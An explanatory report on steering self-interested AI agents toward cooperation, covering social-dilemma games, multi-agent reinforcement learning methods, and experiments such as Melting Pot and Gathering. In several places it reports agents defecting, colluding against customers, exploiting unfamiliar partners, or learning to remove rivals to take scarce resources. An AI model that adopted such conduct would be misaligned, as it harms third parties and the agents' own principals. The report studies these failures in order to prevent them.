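# Steering Groups of Self-Interested AI Agents Toward Cooperation and Away from Conflict

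## What a conflict trap is: the games and terms needed

Cooperation among self-interested AI agents is a research problem in both artificial intelligence and game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. An AI agent is a program that chooses actions to pursue a goal, often on behalf of a person or a firm. When agents with different goals interact, they can settle into a pattern that is bad for all of them. For example, they may exhaust a common resource, lose more in a fight than the thing they are fighting over is worth, or fail to close a deal that both sides wanted.

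*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) gives a low-stakes example. An automated assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes and let its user decide later which booking to keep. This benefits a single user, but if every assistant does it, unneeded bookings fill the restaurants and hardly anyone can get a table. An assistant that stopped while the others continued would only put its own user at a disadvantage. Each assistant is already doing what its user wants, so aligning each one more closely with its user would not help.

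### Payoffs, equilibria and improvements

In game theory, a game consists of a set of agents, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each agent for every combination of actions. A payoff is a number for how much an agent likes a result, and it can measure profit, points or lives saved. An agent is self-interested if it acts to raise its own payoff and gives no weight to the payoffs of others, so a charity that cares only about the streets of its own town counts as self-interested. A strategy is an agent's plan for choosing an action. The plan can be a single action or a set of probabilities over actions. If it uses probabilities, the agent tries to raise its average payoff.

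A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves at least one agent better off and none worse off, and an outcome that allows no such change is Pareto-efficient. An equilibrium may not be Pareto-efficient, because agents who cannot gain by changing strategy alone may still be able to gain by changing together. Two small games show two ways this can happen.

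### The Prisoner's Dilemma: a good outcome that is not an equilibrium

Two agents each choose, once and at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. Each cell gives the row agent's payoff first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes a case with nearly the same payoffs. Two charitable funds each have $10,000 left to give away. Both value a dollar spent against global warming at 2 units. Fund 1 values a dollar spent on cleaning the streets of Town 1 at 3 units, and Fund 2 places the same value on cleaning the streets of Town 2. If both give to the climate, each fund values the outcome at 40,000 units. If both clean their own streets, each values it at 30,000. If one cleans its streets while the other gives to the climate, the first values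 the outcome at 50,000 and the second at 20,000. Dividing these values by 10,000 and then subtracting 2, which doesn't change either fund's choice, gives the table above.

If the other agent cooperates, the row agent gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the other defects, it gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting gets it 1 more in either case, so it does not need to guess what the other will do. Game theorists say that defection strictly dominates cooperation. Both agents defect and get 1 each, although they could have got 2 each by cooperating. Promising to cooperate does not help, because an agent that believes the other's promise still gains by breaking its own.

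Current AI systems play the game much as the theory predicts. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) tested six recent language models on the Prisoner's Dilemma with these same payoffs and on three other dilemmas. When the games were played once and without modification, both large and small models defected throughout, with or without extended reasoning. Cooperating in this table lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2, so each agent does better by defecting, even though both would do better if both cooperated. For mutual cooperation to last, somebody has to make it an equilibrium, for instance by changing the payoffs, repeating the game or letting the agents bind themselves.

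### The Stag Hunt: a good equilibrium that the agents may miss

Two hunters can each go after a stag, which takes both of them, or a hare, which either can catch alone.

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If both hunt stag, neither gains by switching to hare, since that player would get 3 instead of 4. Mutual cooperation is therefore a Nash equilibrium without any enforcement. Both hunting hare is also an equilibrium, since a player who switched to stag alone would get 0 instead of 3.

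Which equilibrium the agents reach depends on what they expect of each other. If the partner hunts stag with probability *p*, hunting stag has an expected payoff of 4*p* and hunting hare has a payoff of 3, so stag is the better choice only if *p* is above three quarters. Game theorists call the stag equilibrium payoff-dominant, because everyone prefers it to the hare equilibrium. They call the hare equilibrium risk-dominant, because hare is the safer choice when an agent is unsure what its partner will do. At even odds, stag has an expected payoff of 2, compared with 3 for hare.

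Talk is more credible here than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent that says it will hunt stag, and expects the other to believe it and do the same, wants to keep its word. It also gains nothing by deceiving its partner into hunting stag, since a hare is worth 3 whatever the partner does. The hunters lack confidence in each other, so a designer who only raised the reward for hunting stag together might change little. Conitzer and Oesterheld call this the problem of equilibrium selection. They note that most AI work has aimed at finding some equilibrium rather than a good one, and standard learning algorithms often come with no better guarantee.

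### Greed, fear and the question of who yields

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, put both games under one definition. Write *R* for the reward of mutual cooperation, *P* for the punishment of mutual defection, *S* for the payoff of the "sucker" who cooperates with a defector, and *T* for the temptation payoff of the agent that defects on a cooperator. A two-agent game is a social dilemma when four conditions hold:

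1. *R* > *P*: mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
2. *R* > *S*: mutual cooperation beats being exploited.
3. 2*R* > *T* + *S*: mutual cooperation also beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
4. Either *T* > *R*, which is greed, or *P* > *S*, which is fear, or both.

Greed is a reason to defect on a partner that cooperates, and fear is a reason to defect on a partner that might defect. The Prisoner's Dilemma contains both, while the Stag Hunt contains only fear. Chicken is the standard example of greed without fear, and it appears below with the payoffs that Leibo and colleagues use.

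| Game | *R* | *P* | *S* | *T* | Greed (*T* > *R*) | Fear (*P* > *S*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | yes | yes |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 | no | yes |
| Chicken | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | yes | no |

Distinguishing greed from fear matters because a remedy can remove one and leave the other. Suppose an authority fines an agent 1.5 for defecting on a cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and fines nothing else. The temptation payoff falls from 3 to 1.5, which removes greed but not fear. The agents now face a kind of Stag Hunt, where mutual cooperation is an equilibrium but they may still fail to reach it.

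In Chicken, two drivers head straight at each other, and to cooperate is to swerve. If both swerve, each gets 3. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. If neither swerves, both get 0. Each driver prefers to swerve if the other will drive on, and to drive on if the other will swerve. The game therefore has two equilibria in which neither driver randomizes. In each, one driver yields, and each driver prefers the equilibrium in which the other does. In a third equilibrium, each driver swerves with probability one half. They then crash one time in four and average 2 each. A public coin toss that names the driver who must yield works like a traffic light and raises each driver's average to 2.5. Neither has a reason to disobey if the other obeys, because the driver told to yield gets 1 instead of 0, and the driver told to go gets 4 instead of 3.

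These tables simplify a great deal. Outside them, as Leibo and colleagues point out, cooperation is a property of an agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions from what it observes, rather than of single moves. Cooperation also comes in degrees.

### The definition, and three things it leaves out

A conflict trap, as a working definition, is a stable outcome that every agent likes less than another feasible outcome. "Stable" means that the outcome is a Nash equilibrium. Mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma is a conflict trap; so are the two hare hunters and the two drivers who gamble on swerving. Its counterpart is a cooperative equilibrium, a stable outcome that every agent prefers to the trap. The word "conflict" is broad here, since nobody need be fighting. (Students of war use the same phrase differently. Paul Collier and Nicholas Sambanis coined it in 2002 for the tendency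 of civil wars to recur in the same countries.)

A trap can lead to a very bad outcome even when interests clash only slightly. Conitzer and Oesterheld show this with a version of the Traveler's Dilemma. Two AI agents each supply one part of a service and choose its quality, from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as its weaker part, and its users care only about how good it is. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the whole service, plus a bonus of 4 for the agent that chose the lower quality, which they split equally if they tie. If both choose 7, each gets 9. But an agent that drops to 6 gets 10, the best reply to 6 is 5, and so on down. The only equilibrium is for both to choose 0, where each agent gets 2 and the users get nothing. An agent's payoff never differs from the quality of the service by more than 4, and with more quality levels the agents' interests can match the users' as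 closely as one likes, yet the agents still undercut each other down to 0.

A zero-sum contest such as chess is not a conflict trap, because one player's gain is the other's loss and no outcome is better for both than another. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) argues that pure opposition is rare. There are 144 distinct games with two players and two actions each if we only rank each player's outcomes from best to worst, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. With three players, some pair nearly always has a chance to cooperate, if only against the remaining player.

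A mistake also differs from a trap, because better information can fix it. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets 0 while the partner gets 3. Both would have done better hunting the stag together, but the lone hunter would switch as soon as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents may defect even if they understand their situation perfectly.

The last case is the easiest to confuse with a trap. When one driver in Chicken yields every time, the payoffs are 4 and 1, and the arrangement is stable. The driver who gets 1 may be right to call this unfair, but the outcome is efficient because any change that helps this driver leaves the other worse off.

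### Where the research came from

Work on groups of interacting programs goes back to the 1970s, and in 1997 Sarit Kraus urged colleagues to study mixed motives, where interests partly agree and partly clash. The cooperative AI programme dates from a December 2020 paper by Dafoe and colleagues, written for a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. They complained that their field had spent too much effort on pure contests such as chess, go and two-player poker, which are mathematically convenient. By their rough count, 10 to 15 percent of the references to multi-agent work in machine-learning papers were to studies of pure conflict, compared with 2 percent in economics. They also distinguished cooperative AI from AI alignment, the effort to make a system pursue what its owner intends. Cooperative AI takes the agents' preferences as given and asks how agents with different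 owners can act to their mutual benefit.

Money and institutions followed quickly. In *Cooperative AI*, a *Nature* commentary, Dafoe, Bachrach and colleagues (2021) made the case to a wider audience and announced the Cooperative AI Foundation, which began with a $15 million commitment. The foundation's first major grant went to Vincent Conitzer's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, and his agenda with Caspar Oesterheld gave the field its theoretical programme. They argue that game theory needs new foundations for AI because software agents can meet exact copies of themselves, read each other's code and simulate each other before acting. The foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (June 2026) responds to a more practical concern, that although most multi-agent systems are still teams under a single operator, agents that different parties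 deploy are starting to meet on shared infrastructure.

Hammond and colleagues, writing for the same foundation, classify failures in groups of agents by the agents' goals and by whether their cooperation is desirable. Miscoordination is failure among agents with the same goal. In one of their experiments, two language models, one trained on American rules for yielding and the other on Indian rules, had to clear a path for an emergency vehicle. They failed in 31 of 40 trials, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40. Conflict is failure among agents whose goals differ but overlap. Collusion is cooperation where others need the agents to compete, as in a market.

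Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" for any outcome in a mixed-motive setting that leaves a Pareto improvement unused, whether or not the outcome is stable. When one hunter waits alone for the stag, that is conflict but not a conflict trap, because a trap must also be an equilibrium. Strictly speaking, two hunters who both go for hare are also in conflict rather than miscoordination, because their preferences are symmetric but not identical. Each would rather be the one who comes home with a hare than the one who waits alone for the stag. In practice the distinction is not sharp, and Hammond and colleagues allow for miscoordination where interests mostly coincide.

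### Four questions for any way out

1. Does a cooperative equilibrium exist? In the Prisoner's Dilemma, played once, it does not, and exhortation will not create one.
2. Will the agents reach it? Two hare hunters can go on hunting hares indefinitely with a better equilibrium open to them.
3. Who gets what in it? A traffic light in Chicken need not be fair. One that favours the same driver anywhere between one third and two thirds of the time still beats gambling for both drivers, and each will want a different light.
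4. Who outside the group pays for it? Two sellers who stop undercutting each other have escaped a Prisoner's Dilemma, and their customers pay the higher price.

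## How learning agents reach or miss cooperation

Two hare hunters would both do better if they both hunted stag, and the rules of their game allow it. Whether agents reach the better equilibrium depends on how they come to choose their actions. In the research below, they use reinforcement learning. An agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a numerical reward, but is never shown the right action. It tries to increase its return, which is the total of its rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less. A reward of 1 arriving *t* steps from now counts as γ to the power *t*, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. One family of methods, which includes Q-learning, estimates the return that follows each action in each situation. After every step, the agent moves its estimate toward the reward it received plus the discounted estimate of the return from its new situation.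 It mostly takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes explores by taking a random one. Another family directly adjusts the probabilities of the actions to raise the average return.

### One reward for the whole team

If one owner runs all the agents and gives them the same reward, such as the number of goals their football team scores, no agent can gain at another's expense. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if both agents receive the sum of the two payoffs in the table, cooperating raises that sum by 1 whatever the partner does, so the dilemma disappears.

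Agents that share a team reward still face the credit assignment problem, because each has to learn from a single number which of its own actions helped. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) describes how simple approaches fail at this. If every agent learns by itself from the team reward, it often receives reward for something a teammate did out of its sight. If one central program controls the whole team, an agent can become lazy. In the paper's football example, one of two players has become the better scorer. The team does worse on average when the weaker player shoots, so that player learns to stop shooting and never improves.

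A common way around both problems is centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, usually in a simulation, the learning program sees everything that all the agents see and do. Once the agents are at work, each has only its own observations. The difficulty is to learn the value of joint actions in a form that each agent can later use alone. Value decomposition networks (VDN), the method of Sunehag and colleagues, do it in four steps:

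1. Each agent has a network that takes in its own past observations and actions and gives a number for every action open to it.
2. During training, the program adds up the numbers for the actions the agents actually took. This sum is its estimate of the team's return.
3. When the team reward arrives, the program compares the estimate with that reward plus the discounted best sum at the next step. It then adjusts all the networks to shrink the difference.
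4. After training, the program drops the sum. Each agent takes the action to which its own network gives the highest number.

The last step works because a sum is largest when each of its terms is largest. It also greatly reduces computation, because ten agents with five actions each have nearly ten million joint actions but only fifty individual ones.

Sunehag and colleagues compared VDN with independent and centralised learners on seven two-player tasks in small mazes, with ten training runs each. VDN did much better than either. In one task, Fetch, the team scored 3 points when a player picked up an object and 5 when it brought the object back. Every point went to the team as a whole, but each agent's own value estimate came to rise when that agent was about to score. The lazy agent still appeared on the Fetch map with a single narrow corridor, until the researchers had the agents share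 network weights.

A plain sum can still mislead a team, as a small game in Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, shows. Agent 1 first chooses between two games. In the safe one, the team gets 7 whatever the agents do. In the other, the team gets the following:

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
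| **Agent 1 plays A** | 0 | 1 |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | 1 | 8 |

The best plan is to enter this second game and both play B. But VDN has to estimate each cell as the sum of one number for agent 1's action and one for agent 2's. If all four cells come up equally often, the closest fit gives each agent −0.75 for A and 3.25 for B. The estimate for both playing B is then 6.5 instead of 8. That is less than the safe game's 7, so agent 1 picks the safe game. When Rashid and colleagues trained VDN on this problem, it learned a value of 6.51, and the agents got 7.

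Their own method, QMIX, replaces the addition with a mixing network that computes the team's value from the agents' numbers. It can combine the numbers nonlinearly, as long as the team's value never falls when one agent's number rises. Rashid and colleagues guarantee this by allowing no negative weights in the mixing network. Other networks set those weights from the full state of the game, which is available only in training. The rule is less restrictive than a sum, but it still ensures that when each agent picks its own best action, the joint action is also the best one. QMIX learned the correct value of 8, and the team collected it. On 14 StarCraft II battles, where each unit is a separate agent with limited sight, QMIX also had the highest average win rate of the methods they compared.

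The looser rule assumes that an agent can rank its actions without knowing what its teammates are doing at that moment. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that some problems allow no such ranking, and the Stag Hunt is one of them. Adding the two hunters' payoffs gives the team 8 if both hunt stag, 6 if both hunt hare and 3 if they split up, so an agent's best action is whichever one its partner takes. QMIX cannot represent this table exactly. It may still find the best joint action, as it did in a similar table that Rashid and colleagues tried, but they also cite later work in which the rule can keep it from the best policy. More generally, two hare hunters with a shared reward are still at an equilibrium, because neither can raise the team's payoff by switching alone, even though their interests don't conflict.

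### Conventions that fail with a new partner

A team can also do perfectly in training and badly with anyone else. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers, without talking, and earn a reward only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers pay 1 point and the tenth pays 0.9. Agents that train by self-play, in which one program plays both sides, settle on one of the nine because those pay most, but which one they settle on is chance. Two agents from different training runs therefore usually pull different levers and get nothing. If strangers pick at random among the nine, they match one time in nine and average 0.11 points. The sensible choice is the lever that pays 0.9, because it is the only one that both can single out without having met.

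Zero-shot coordination means doing well at the first meeting with a partner one has never trained with. Hu and colleagues ask what learning method designers should agree on if their agents will later have to work together, as cars from different makers must on the road. They propose other-play, which is self-play with one change. In every training episode, the program gives each agent a different random relabelling of the game, drawn from a supplied list of the game's symmetries, which are the relabellings that leave it otherwise unchanged. An agent cannot rely on "the third lever", because its partner's third lever is a different one, so it learns to pull the lever with the 0.9 reward.

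They tested this on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and must communicate through a limited supply of hints. The top score is 25. Swapping the card colours doesn't change the game, so other-play shuffled them during training.

| Training method | Score with training partner | Score with agents from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
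| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Extra prediction task and other-play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The four score almost equally with their own training partners, so the problem doesn't show in those scores. In one failing pair, an agent hinted a certain colour to tell its partner to discard its first card, but the partner took the hint as a request to play its second. The extra task in the lower rows, guessing whether a card is playable, helped somewhat more by itself than shuffling the colours did, so other-play is not the only way to discourage private codes. Combining the two worked best.

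Hu and colleagues also had 20 members of a board game club play one game with their best other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. The players averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. This was a small trial of a single game. Other-play also requires the designer to know the game's symmetries beforehand. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, found that several policies can be equally good by other-play's measure and still be incompatible, so two designers who both use the method may end up with agents that fail to coordinate. A rule for breaking such ties solves the formal problem, but designers who could agree on an arbitrary rule in advance could also agree directly on which lever to choose.

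### When the rewards belong to different owners

All of this assumes a common reward. When the agents belong to different owners, it is tempting to add the owners' payoffs together and train every agent on the total, but nobody is in a position to impose this. Each owner trains its own agent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that learns from the total will cooperate, and one that learns from its own payoff will defect. If both owners choose the total, they get 2 each. If only one does, that owner gets 0 and the other gets 3, and if neither does they get 1 each. The choice of what to train on is therefore the same Prisoner's Dilemma over again. Adding also requires a common unit. An owner who stated its payoffs in units ten times as large would pull the total its own way. (Agents that receive only a part of each other's reward come later.)

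When agents have no common reward, researchers usually start with independent learners. Each one improves its policy from its own reward and treats the other agents as part of its environment. The Gathering and Wolfpack experiments in the next section use learners of this kind. In the two small games, one can work out by hand what such learners end up doing.

Let *p* be the probability that the row agent cooperates and *q* the probability that its partner does. Weighting each payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma by its probability gives the row agent an average of

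2*pq* + 3(1 − *p*)*q* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 1 + 2*q* − *p*.

A learner that follows the gradient changes *p* in proportion to the slope of this expression with respect to *p*. The slope is −1, whatever *q* is. The agent therefore lowers *p* until it reaches 0, and its partner does the same with *q*. Starting both agents at 99 percent cooperation only delays the result. The term 2*q* shows how much the agent gains from its partner's cooperation, but the agent does not control *q*, so the term drops out of the slope. (Learners that take account of how their own conduct changes *q* are the subject of a later section.)

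In the Stag Hunt, where cooperating means hunting stag, the average payoff is

4*pq* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 + (4*q* − 3)*p*.

The slope is now 4*q* − 3, which is positive only if the partner hunts stag more than three quarters of the time. The partner's slope is 4*p* − 3, so the sum *p* + *q* changes at the rate 4(*p* + *q*) − 6. If the sum starts above 1.5, it grows until both agents always hunt stag, and if it starts below 1.5, it shrinks until neither does. The difference between *p* and *q* shrinks toward zero. For example, agents that start at 0.9 and 0.65 end up always hunting stag. The first agent initially becomes less likely to hunt stag, because its partner does so less than three quarters of the time, but the partner's probability rises faster than the first agent's falls. Agents that both start at 0.7 end up always hunting hare, though each began by hunting stag more often than not.

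An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a learning process ends at that equilibrium. The possible starting points form a square with sides of length 1. The stag equilibrium's basin is the corner triangle where *p* + *q* exceeds 1.5, which covers one eighth of the square. Starting points in the other seven eighths lead to the hare equilibrium.

Hare has the larger basin because it is risk-dominant. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten define the risk-dominant equilibrium as the one where the product of the two agents' losses from switching alone is larger. An agent that switches alone loses 3 at the hare equilibrium and 1 at the stag equilibrium, so the products are 9 and 1. In a game that treats both agents alike, as this one does, the risk-dominant action is the one with the higher expected payoff when the other agent is equally likely to choose either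 action. If the reward for catching the stag together rose from 4 to 5, the stag basin would grow from an eighth of all starts to about a third. The reward would have to rise to 6 for stag to be as likely as hare.

If these hunters share a reward, so that both learn from the sum of their payoffs, the same calculation gives a slope of 8*q* − 3 for *p*, and they reach the stag whenever *p* + *q* starts above 0.75. That covers about 72 percent of the square of starting points, compared with 12.5 percent when each learns from its own payoff. From the remaining 28 percent, they can still fall into the poor convention even though they share a reward.

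These fractions describe the game and are not forecasts, because real agents do not start at points spread evenly over the square, and the boundary is in a different place under other learning rules.

### Larger groups and moving targets

Cooperation in the Stag Hunt gets much harder as the group grows. Suppose ten hunters must all go after the stag to catch it, with the same payoffs as before. If each of the other nine takes part with probability *q*, hunting stag pays 4*q*⁹ on average and hunting hare still pays 3. Stag is the better choice only if *q*⁹ exceeds three quarters, so *q* must be above roughly 97 percent, compared with 75 percent for a single partner. If each member of the group hunts stag 95 percent of the time, hunting stag pays only about 2.5 on average, which is less than hare pays, so all ten will learn to hunt hare instead.

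Exploration makes this worse. A learner that sometimes tries a random action will pick hare in half of those cases. For two hunters who have already learned to hunt stag, stag remains the better choice as long as each explores less than half the time. With ten hunters, that limit falls to about 6 percent. Above the limit, the agents can unlearn a good equilibrium because they are all exploring.

The underlying cause is non-stationarity. The mathematical guarantees for Q-learning assume that an action in a given situation always has the same average consequences. This isn't true for an independent learner, because its environment includes other agents that are also learning. If the partner's *q* falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the value of hunting stag falls from 3.2 to 2, and an estimate built up from earlier rounds is out of date. Rashid and colleagues note that independent Q-learning therefore has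 no guarantee of converging, even with unlimited exploration, though it does surprisingly well in practice. Such agents therefore need testing, but the lack of a guarantee doesn't rule them out.

### Testing agents with strangers

In most experiments, researchers test agents with the same partners they had in training. DeepMind tried to change this with *Melting Pot*, a set of test games. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) illustrate the need for this with a maker of self-driving cars that cannot know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. The cars have to do well in both cases, alongside human drivers and rival makes.

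In the Melting Pot test, researchers train a population of agents in a game's physical world, which the agents may explore as much as they like. They then put the agents into that world with a "background population" of players they have never met. The agents get no further training during the test. In some scenarios, a few strangers join a mostly trained group, which shows whether the group's cooperation survives. In others, a few trained agents join a crowd of strangers and have to pick up its customs. A third kind fills every place with copies of a single agent to show what would happen if everyone behaved that way. The first version had over 80 test scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) extended the test to more than 50 game worlds and 250 scenarios, most of them with mixed motives.

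In 2021, Leibo and colleagues found that agents trained to maximise the group's total reward often coped less well with unfamiliar partners than agents trained on their own rewards. A likely reason is that an agent whose partners have always restrained themselves never learns how to respond to a partner that doesn't.

A good score in Melting Pot is not by itself evidence of cooperation. The main measure is the trained agents' average reward, which leaves out the rewards of the unfamiliar background players they meet, so an agent that exploits those players can score well. Agapiou and colleagues suggest also measuring how well the background players do, as a sign of how such agents might affect people.

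The test has also taken a lot of resources to run, and later work has not always used it. *CoDreamer* (2024), which is about agents that communicate, used four Melting Pot games but openly left out the scenarios with strangers. It also summed the individual rewards into one. Its gains were therefore measured in a team that trained together.

*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) speeds up training by rebuilding nine games, mostly from Melting Pot 2.0, to run on graphics processors. A billion training steps in Coins, one of the simpler games, took under 3 hours, compared with about 150 or 1,300 hours with Melting Pot 2.0, depending on the software. Average returns differ greatly between individual and shared rewards, as the table shows for the same learning algorithm.

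| Game | What cooperation requires | Individual reward | Shared reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | Leaving the other player's coins alone | 39 | 164 |
| Commons Harvest: Open | Leaving enough apples for them to regrow | 67 | 420 |
| Clean Up | Cleaning a river so that apples can grow | 0 | 970 |
| Coop Mining | Mining gold together instead of iron alone | 446 | 726 |

In Clean Up, agents that kept part of their own reward and shared the rest did even better, scoring 1,780. Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to problems with credit assignment and lazy agents, which Sunehag and colleagues had also found in teams.

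These figures come from agents playing with the partners they trained with. SocialJax reduced the compute needed for training, but its main experiments do not repeat Melting Pot's test with unfamiliar partners. Its closest analysis mixes agents trained on the shared reward with agents trained on their own individual rewards. In the open version of Commons Harvest, a single self-interested agent severely cut the others' returns by picking the last apple in a patch, after which nothing grew back. The 420 in the table may therefore be a poor estimate of what the group would get where an outsider can enter.

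### Learners that value the future

So far, each agent has considered only the current round. If the same agents meet again and remember what happened, defecting now can lower an agent's later payoffs. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, worked out when this is enough to keep reinforcement learners cooperating. In their basic game, cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by *c* and raises its partner's by *b*. With *b* = 2 and *c* = 1, this is the Prisoner's Dilemma used in this report, with 1 subtracted from every payoff.

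They assume that both agents follow some rule, then calculate the long-run return of every action in every situation. If the rule's action is strictly the best in every situation, learners near the rule will move back to it. In the one-shot game, only mutual defection meets this condition. Geng and colleagues did find that Q-learners can appear to cooperate in that game if they start with optimistic estimates and explore little (less than about 29 percent of the time when *b* = 2 and *c* = 1). But defection is still the better action, and the cooperation disappears once the learners explore enough to discover this.

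In the repeated game, when agents remember only the last round, there are two cooperative rules that an agent can have no incentive to break. Under Grim Trigger, an agent cooperates until its partner defects and then defects for good. With the payoffs used here, breaking the rule gains an agent 1 now and loses it 1 in every later round, so the agent does worse overall if the discount factor γ is above one half. However, a single random defection ends cooperation forever, and Geng and colleagues found that Grim Trigger becomes unstable when γ is high and agents rarely explore.

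Under the other rule, Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, an agent cooperates if both agents made the same choice in the last round and defects if they differed. After a single defection, both agents defect once and then return to cooperating, so the rule is robust to mistakes, but the punishment is mild. Here a defector gains 1 now and loses 1 in the next round. Because the later loss counts for less, the rule is not stable for any γ below 1. In general, stability requires γ > *c*/(*b* − *c*), which is possible only if the benefit *b* is more than twice the cost *c*.

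Geng and colleagues ran their simulations with *b* = 5 and *c* = 1. At these values, Win-Stay, Lose-Shift is stable if γ exceeds one quarter, and they set γ at 0.999. Agents that began by always defecting moved to this rule. These patient learners came to cooperate, but in a game where cooperating required only a small sacrifice relative to the benefit it produced. With the payoffs in the standard table, patience alone would not have made the rule stable.

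Here too, cooperation is harder to sustain in larger groups. In one of Geng and colleagues' games, each group member can pay into a pot, which is multiplied and shared equally. The multiplier is 2.8 in good times and 1.2 in bad times. Defectors make bad times more likely, and only full cooperation brings the good times back. By their formula, even very patient learners can sustain cooperation only in groups of up to four. As the group grows, each member has less influence on what happens next, and so less reason to cooperate.

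Cooperation is stable under these conditions, but always defecting was also stable in the repeated game, and the agents escaped it by luck. A learner estimates the value of its actions from a limited batch of experiences, which can happen to make cooperation look better than it is. In a Stag Hunt, Geng and colleagues found that the rate at which agents escape mutual defection falls exponentially as batches grow. Noise can also push agents out of cooperation. Geng and colleagues showed that agents leave defection more readily than cooperation if exploration is rare and cooperation is risk-dominant. Cooperation was risk-dominant in their Stag Hunt because a hunter got only 2 or 1 for hunting hare. It is not risk-dominant in this report's Stag Hunt, where a hare is always worth 3.

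## Scarcity, abundance and the onset of conflict

The games so far had fixed payoffs. But payoffs often depend on the supply of something that all the agents want, such as fish, road space or computing time. The same agents may leave each other alone when supply is high and fight when it is low. Here, a resource is scarce when there is less of it than the agents could use. Ten apples a day are plenty for two agents that can eat only one each, but scarce for two agents that can sell any number of them.

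Shortages also differ in how supply responds to use. When agents compete for a flow, new units arrive at a fixed rate, and a unit that one agent takes is lost to the others. A renewable stock, such as a fishery, grows back from what the agents leave, so heavy use today cuts supply tomorrow. Congestion occurs when too many agents use a resource with fixed capacity, such as a server or a road, at the same time. AI agents already share resources that can run short in such ways. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, by Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues, gives computing power, open-source codebases and public databases as examples.

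### When it pays to remove a rival

In a toy case of rivalry over a flow, two agents share a supply of *A* apples per step, and each can eat at most one apple per step. Uneaten apples rot. In peace, each agent eats *A*/2 apples per step, up to its limit of 1. One agent has the chance to knock the other out for 20 steps and eat alone.

| Supply *A* | Eats per step in peace | Eats per step alone | Gain over 20 steps |
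|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 5 |
| 1.9 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Attacking also takes time. If an agent misses two steps of eating while it aims, an attack at *A* = 1.9 means giving up 1.9 apples to gain 1, so peace holds even when there is slightly too little for both agents. At *A* = 1, it means giving up 1 apple to gain 10.

If we ignore the time spent aiming, a supply of *A* = 1.5 produces a Prisoner's Dilemma. Two peaceful agents eat 0.75 each. If only one attacks, it keeps its rival knocked out and eats 1 while the rival eats nothing. If both attack, they take turns eating alone and average 0.5 each, while half an apple rots at every step. At *A* = 1, a single agent can eat the whole supply, so fighting wastes no apples. The contest is then zero-sum, and peace would not increase the total eaten. When apples are plentiful, agents gain nothing from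 fighting. In this example, the conflict trap therefore lies between extreme shortage and plenty.

### Gathering and Wolfpack

In 2017, Leibo and colleagues tested whether learning agents would start such fights without being rewarded for fighting. In their Gathering game, two agents move around a small grid and get 1 point for each apple they collect. A collected apple grows back after a set number of frames. The agents can also fire a beam, and an agent hit twice leaves the game for a set time. Hitting a rival earns no points, so the only reason to do it is to collect apples without competition.

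Each agent learned independently with its own small neural network. The researchers trained pairs for 40 million steps under different settings and measured how often the agents fired while both were in play. Agents became highly aggressive when apples grew back slowly or a hit removed a rival for a long time, and less aggressive when apples grew back quickly or removals were short. These differences appeared early in training, and when further training changed the rate of fire, it nearly always raised it. Leibo and colleagues call the removal time the cost of conflict, but a longer removal also benefits the attacker more, as in the toy case.

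The researchers then matched agents trained with plentiful apples against agents trained with scarce ones and averaged their scores to fill in a two-by-two payoff table. Most of the resulting social dilemmas were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Agents had an incentive to fire because being the only one not firing was worse than both firing, when the two at least took turns having the apples to themselves.

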